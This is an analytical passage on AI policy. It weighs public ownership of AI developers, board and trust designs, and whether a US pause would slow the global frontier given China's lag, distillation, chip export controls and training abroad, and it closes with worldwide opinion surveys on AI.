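If the government owned part of an AI company, it would be regulating itself. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, 2016) studies this situation by comparing public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws. It covers more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The comparison controls for size and other differences between the facilities.

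| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals committing high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more |
| Water utilities breaking monitoring rules | 29% more likely |
| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke clean air rules | 20% less likely |

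Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers find it harder to pay for compliance, because they may need elected officials to approve higher taxes or prices. Regulators also have less reason to punish another part of government, since taxpayers end up paying the fine and public managers can ask politicians to intervene. Both problems could arise in AI. If the public owned half of OpenAI, half of any fine would come out of the public's fund.

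The parallel with AI is limited because Konisky and Teodoro studied mostly local services, which do not compete in a technological race. They also could not assign ownership at random, so the differences may partly arise because towns own the facilities that private companies find hardest to run well. The differences are also moderate. If 20 in every 100 private plants broke the rules, a 9% higher likelihood would mean that about 22 in every 100 public ones did. The study gives a reason to expect weaker enforcement of a safety law against publicly owned developers, but it does not show that they would train models faster.

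### Designs that would favor caution

A government could give up the income from ownership but keep some control through a golden share, a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. The United States received one in 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. The share gives the government no claim on profits. According to R Street, the Trump administration used its power to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials used the veto to protect jobs and keep production going, and they might do the same at an AI company, even with no dividend at stake.

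Purpose trusts would separate the two rights more thoroughly. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes them as a way to put public purposes ahead of profit and allow for different visions of AI. The closest large-scale evidence comes from Denmark, where charitable foundations control some of the biggest companies. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that such companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. But patient owners don't necessarily want to move slowly. Novo Nordisk, which is controlled by a foundation, expanded very quickly when demand for its weight-loss drugs surged.

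Another option is to pay citizens from a broad fund. Norway's wealth fund may not hold more than 10% of a public company outside real estate, according to Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*. *Liberals Must Oppose Nationalizing AI* (Ritz, 2026) points out that most wealth funds take small stakes in many companies. If AI made up 40% of such a fund and AI shares fell by a fifth, the fund would lose 8%, and the family's $4,000 payment would fall by $320 instead of $800. Basing payments on the fund's average value over five years, as Alaska does with its withdrawals, would cut the first year's drop in the payment to $64. But small stakes carry few votes, so the government would need a golden share or a law to keep control.

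A board with a safety mandate could be weak if employees and investors want speed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose duty was to humanity rather than investors, dismissed Sam Altman because it no longer trusted him to be candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Many of the employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. A government commission would be harder to push aside than a small nonprofit board, but employees could still threaten to leave.

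Outside directors can also have less effect than people expect. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies that had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards with similar companies that a 1994 reform had exempted. Worker directors did not reduce investment and may have increased it. With half the seats, the Sanders commission would have more power than those workers had, especially if the law required a board vote before every large training run, because a tie would then stop the run.

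Letting the commission coordinate rival companies would probably do the most to slow the frontier. An owner of half of every developer gains nothing when one takes customers from another, so it has less reason than a private owner to pay for a race between them. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that airline tickets cost 3% to 7% more because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines. Other economists dispute that result. If it is right, income rights can weaken competition when one owner holds shares in all the competitors. The Sanders bill would forbid the commission to use its votes to coordinate rivals, which protects customers from higher prices but also rules out a joint pause. Congress could add an exception for safety pauses.

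## Whether one country's decision slows the worldwide frontier

If Congress allowed a joint pause and every American developer stopped training better models for a year, developers in China and elsewhere could continue. The fourth premise, that public decisions slow the worldwide frontier, therefore depends on how far the leading foreign developer is behind the American companies and how fast it advances once they stop.

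### The smaller of two numbers

We can measure capability in months of progress at the leader's normal speed, and set the leader's level at zero on the day it pauses. Without a pause, the leader reaches level c after c months. If it stops for T months and then resumes at its old speed, it gets there after T + c months. A follower that trails by L months and keeps its speed gets there after L + c months. The frontier is wherever the first of them has reached, so

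delay = the smaller of T and L

Suppose American companies pause for 12 months and the follower is four months behind them. A system they would have released three months into the pause appears at seven months instead, because the follower builds it. Without the follower, it would have appeared at 15 months. The pause therefore delays the frontier by four months, and the follower pulls ahead during the other eight. A four-month pause would have caused the same delay and left the two countries level.

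The formula also applies to companies within the United States. If one company pauses and its closest rival is a month behind, the pause delays the frontier by at most a month, however long it lasts.

Epoch AI calculated the four-month lag by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The figure is the average lag of the best open-weight models between January and late May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the figure is a convenient proxy for the gap between the two countries. But Alibaba also sells access to closed Chinese models, and Google and OpenAI have released open American ones.

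The figure also depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better after allowing for statistical error. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the true gap is probably larger.

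### How far behind China is

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four months to 14, the time it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 after its release in March 2023. That analysis stops in December 2025, but later tests give similar figures. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, using some tests whose questions were not public.

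Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity are a little lower. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, well below the newest frontier models. Some observers thought the gap had closed, and Axios headlined its report on the release *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index had already reported near parity, with a gap of 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). A percentage gap in test scores is hard to convert into months, because models bunch together on tests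 that have become easy for all of them.

*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to Epoch AI's average to allow for models that American companies use internally before release. The best current estimate of the American lead is therefore about seven months by public releases and perhaps nine with internal models included. On the simple formula, a year's pause would slow the frontier by seven to nine months.

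David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers. He has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Under the formula, he is right that if China keeps its speed, each month of pause American voters choose shortens the US lead by a month.

All these estimates measure how long ago the leader had the abilities the follower has now. The calculation needs the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, makes the same distinction. A follower that is seven months behind and moves at half the leader's old speed will take 14 months to reach the leader's present level.

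### Followers that lose their guide

Chinese developers may well slow down if American ones stop. One reason is distillation, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes as prompting one model and using its answers to train another. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told a Senate committee about distillation campaigns that together involved more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article suggests that Chinese developers may briefly advance faster than American ones but will never overtake them, because they depend on copying.

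Followers also learn just from seeing what is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting," after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It also applies the term to stolen secrets and to training data that gets cheaper after a few months.

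The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about six and a half of those months. The evidence for the distillation figure is thin, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

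If the United States paused, Chinese developers would still have about seven months of American progress to copy, and would slow down only as they reached the last American models. Suppose they then moved at half speed, so that they took 7 + 2c months to reach the level the United States would have reached c months into the pause. A system due one month into the pause would arrive eight months late, and one due three months in would arrive ten months late. Anything due more than five months in would come from the United States first, 12 months late, which is the length of the pause. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for policy is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down.

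Chinese developers might instead speed up at that point, since they would have models as good as the ones that now write most of Anthropic's code. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that AI systems doing research need chips to run on, and puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. That is well below the Institute for Progress's ratio, but still large enough to make it difficult for Chinese developers to speed up.

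American companies could also wait longer before releasing finished models to the public. This would not slow the frontier by itself, but it would leave followers with less to copy. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve the American lead and possibly widen it. A government that wanted the longest possible pause could therefore delay releases first and stop training later, when L was larger.

### Export controls on chips

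Limits on chip sales also slow followers. After the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in data centers abroad, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, reportedly pushed back its releases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the new rules and blocks on distillation could together widen China's lag to nine months. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, claims such measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a lead that long, a one-year pause would delay the frontier by a full year without letting China overtake.

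Some companies have gotten around the controls, however. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that controls hold back a country's whole AI sector more than they hold back any single training run. A company short of chips can still give most of them to its best model, so the shortage may increase the lag at the frontier by less than its size would lead us to expect. The effect could also fade over several years. Epoch AI describes Chinese hardware as catching up, although Huawei's system for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

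### Training that moves and research that continues

American companies might get around a ban on training by moving it to another country. If the ban covered only data centers in the United States, it would slow the frontier only until they had moved. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would take part in a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, so for some companies a move could take only weeks.

China's ban on bitcoin mining slowed it worldwide only temporarily. Miners earn bitcoins by running specialised computers, and in the spring of 2021 nearly half of the world's mining power was in China, more than in any other country. The Chinese government then shut the industry down. Worldwide mining power fell by about half, but by the end of the year, after a setback of about seven months, it was back near its old peak because miners had shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan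 and other countries.

Frontier training is harder to move, since it needs tens of thousands of chips linked together in one place and a great deal of electricity. The United States can also refuse to license chip exports, whereas China had no such power over mining machines already in private hands. Congress could also apply the law to companies instead of data centers, so that an American developer would break it even by training abroad.

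A pause can also set the leader back by less than its full length. Researchers could still test ideas on small models, study the systems they already had, and use those systems to write code. Companies could keep building data centers, which would make the first training run after the pause larger than it would otherwise have been. If these gains amounted to a quarter of normal progress, a 12-month pause would set American companies back only nine months. Parrack thinks pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall. If so, it would also do little to slow the frontier. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, though, so a halt that also covered large experiments would leave researchers less to do.

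The table shows how late a system due a year after the start of a 12-month American pause would be.

| Assumptions | Delay |
|---|---|
| China trails by four months and keeps its speed | 4 months |
| China trails by seven months and keeps its speed | 7 months |
| China trails by nine months and keeps its speed | 9 months |
| China trails by seven months and moves at half speed after catching up | 12 months |
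| The same, and American companies make a quarter of their normal progress during the pause | 9 months |
| American companies resume training abroad after three months | 3 months |

Slower followers and tighter chip controls lengthen the estimated delay, while training abroad and continued research shorten it. Training abroad can shorten it the most, to almost nothing, and is also the problem American lawmakers can do most to prevent.

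### Publics outside the United States

An American law that slowed AI would also slow it for the other 96% of the world's people. They face the same dangers but cannot vote in American elections, and many are more hopeful about AI than Americans are. In early 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 50% in the United States, among the highest, and 16% in South Korea, the lowest.

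Optimism about AI is especially common in Asia's developing economies. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index published in 2025, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39% of Americans. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. About three in five people in emerging economies, including India and Nigeria, were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. But 70% of the whole sample thought AI needed regulation, so optimism about AI doesn't imply opposition to rules.

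Chinese answers are harder to interpret. Pew did not survey China, and Ipsos cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and connected than the population. People may also hide opinions the government would dislike. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) tested this by giving some respondents a list of statements and asking only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal a view on any one statement. Support for the government was about 25 percentage points lower than when people answered directly. AI is a less sensitive subject than the Communist Party, but the government promotes AI heavily, and the press has less freedom to report its dangers. Censorship can't explain all of the optimism, since people in India and Indonesia are hopeful too.

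None of these surveys included a question about whether developers should slow the frontier. Someone in Jakarta may like using a chatbot without wanting a more powerful one. Still, a proposal to slow the frontier would probably get less support in a worldwide vote than in an American one, and it might fail. If people in rich countries made up a sixth of the world's voters and 60% of them wanted a slower pace, a worldwide majority would require more than 48% of everyone else to agree.

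Jones's model suggests why poorer countries might vote for speed. With γ at 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the American average, roughly what the average Chinese person consumes after adjusting for prices, values a year of life at only three-quarters of a year's consumption. In the model, that person should accept AI that raises growth to 10% a year even at an annual extinction risk of 13%. The exact figure is unreliable, because the formula gives life a negative value for people much poorer than that. The argument also depends on the growth reaching poor countries, which would have no say over the American companies that produced it.

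The chip supply chain gives a few small electorates unusual power over the pace of AI development. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. In the Ipsos survey, only 36% of Dutch people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, a smaller share than in the United States. The Dutch government has limited ASML's sales to China, largely at Washington's urging. To slow American developers too, Dutch voters would have to persuade their government to defy the United States.
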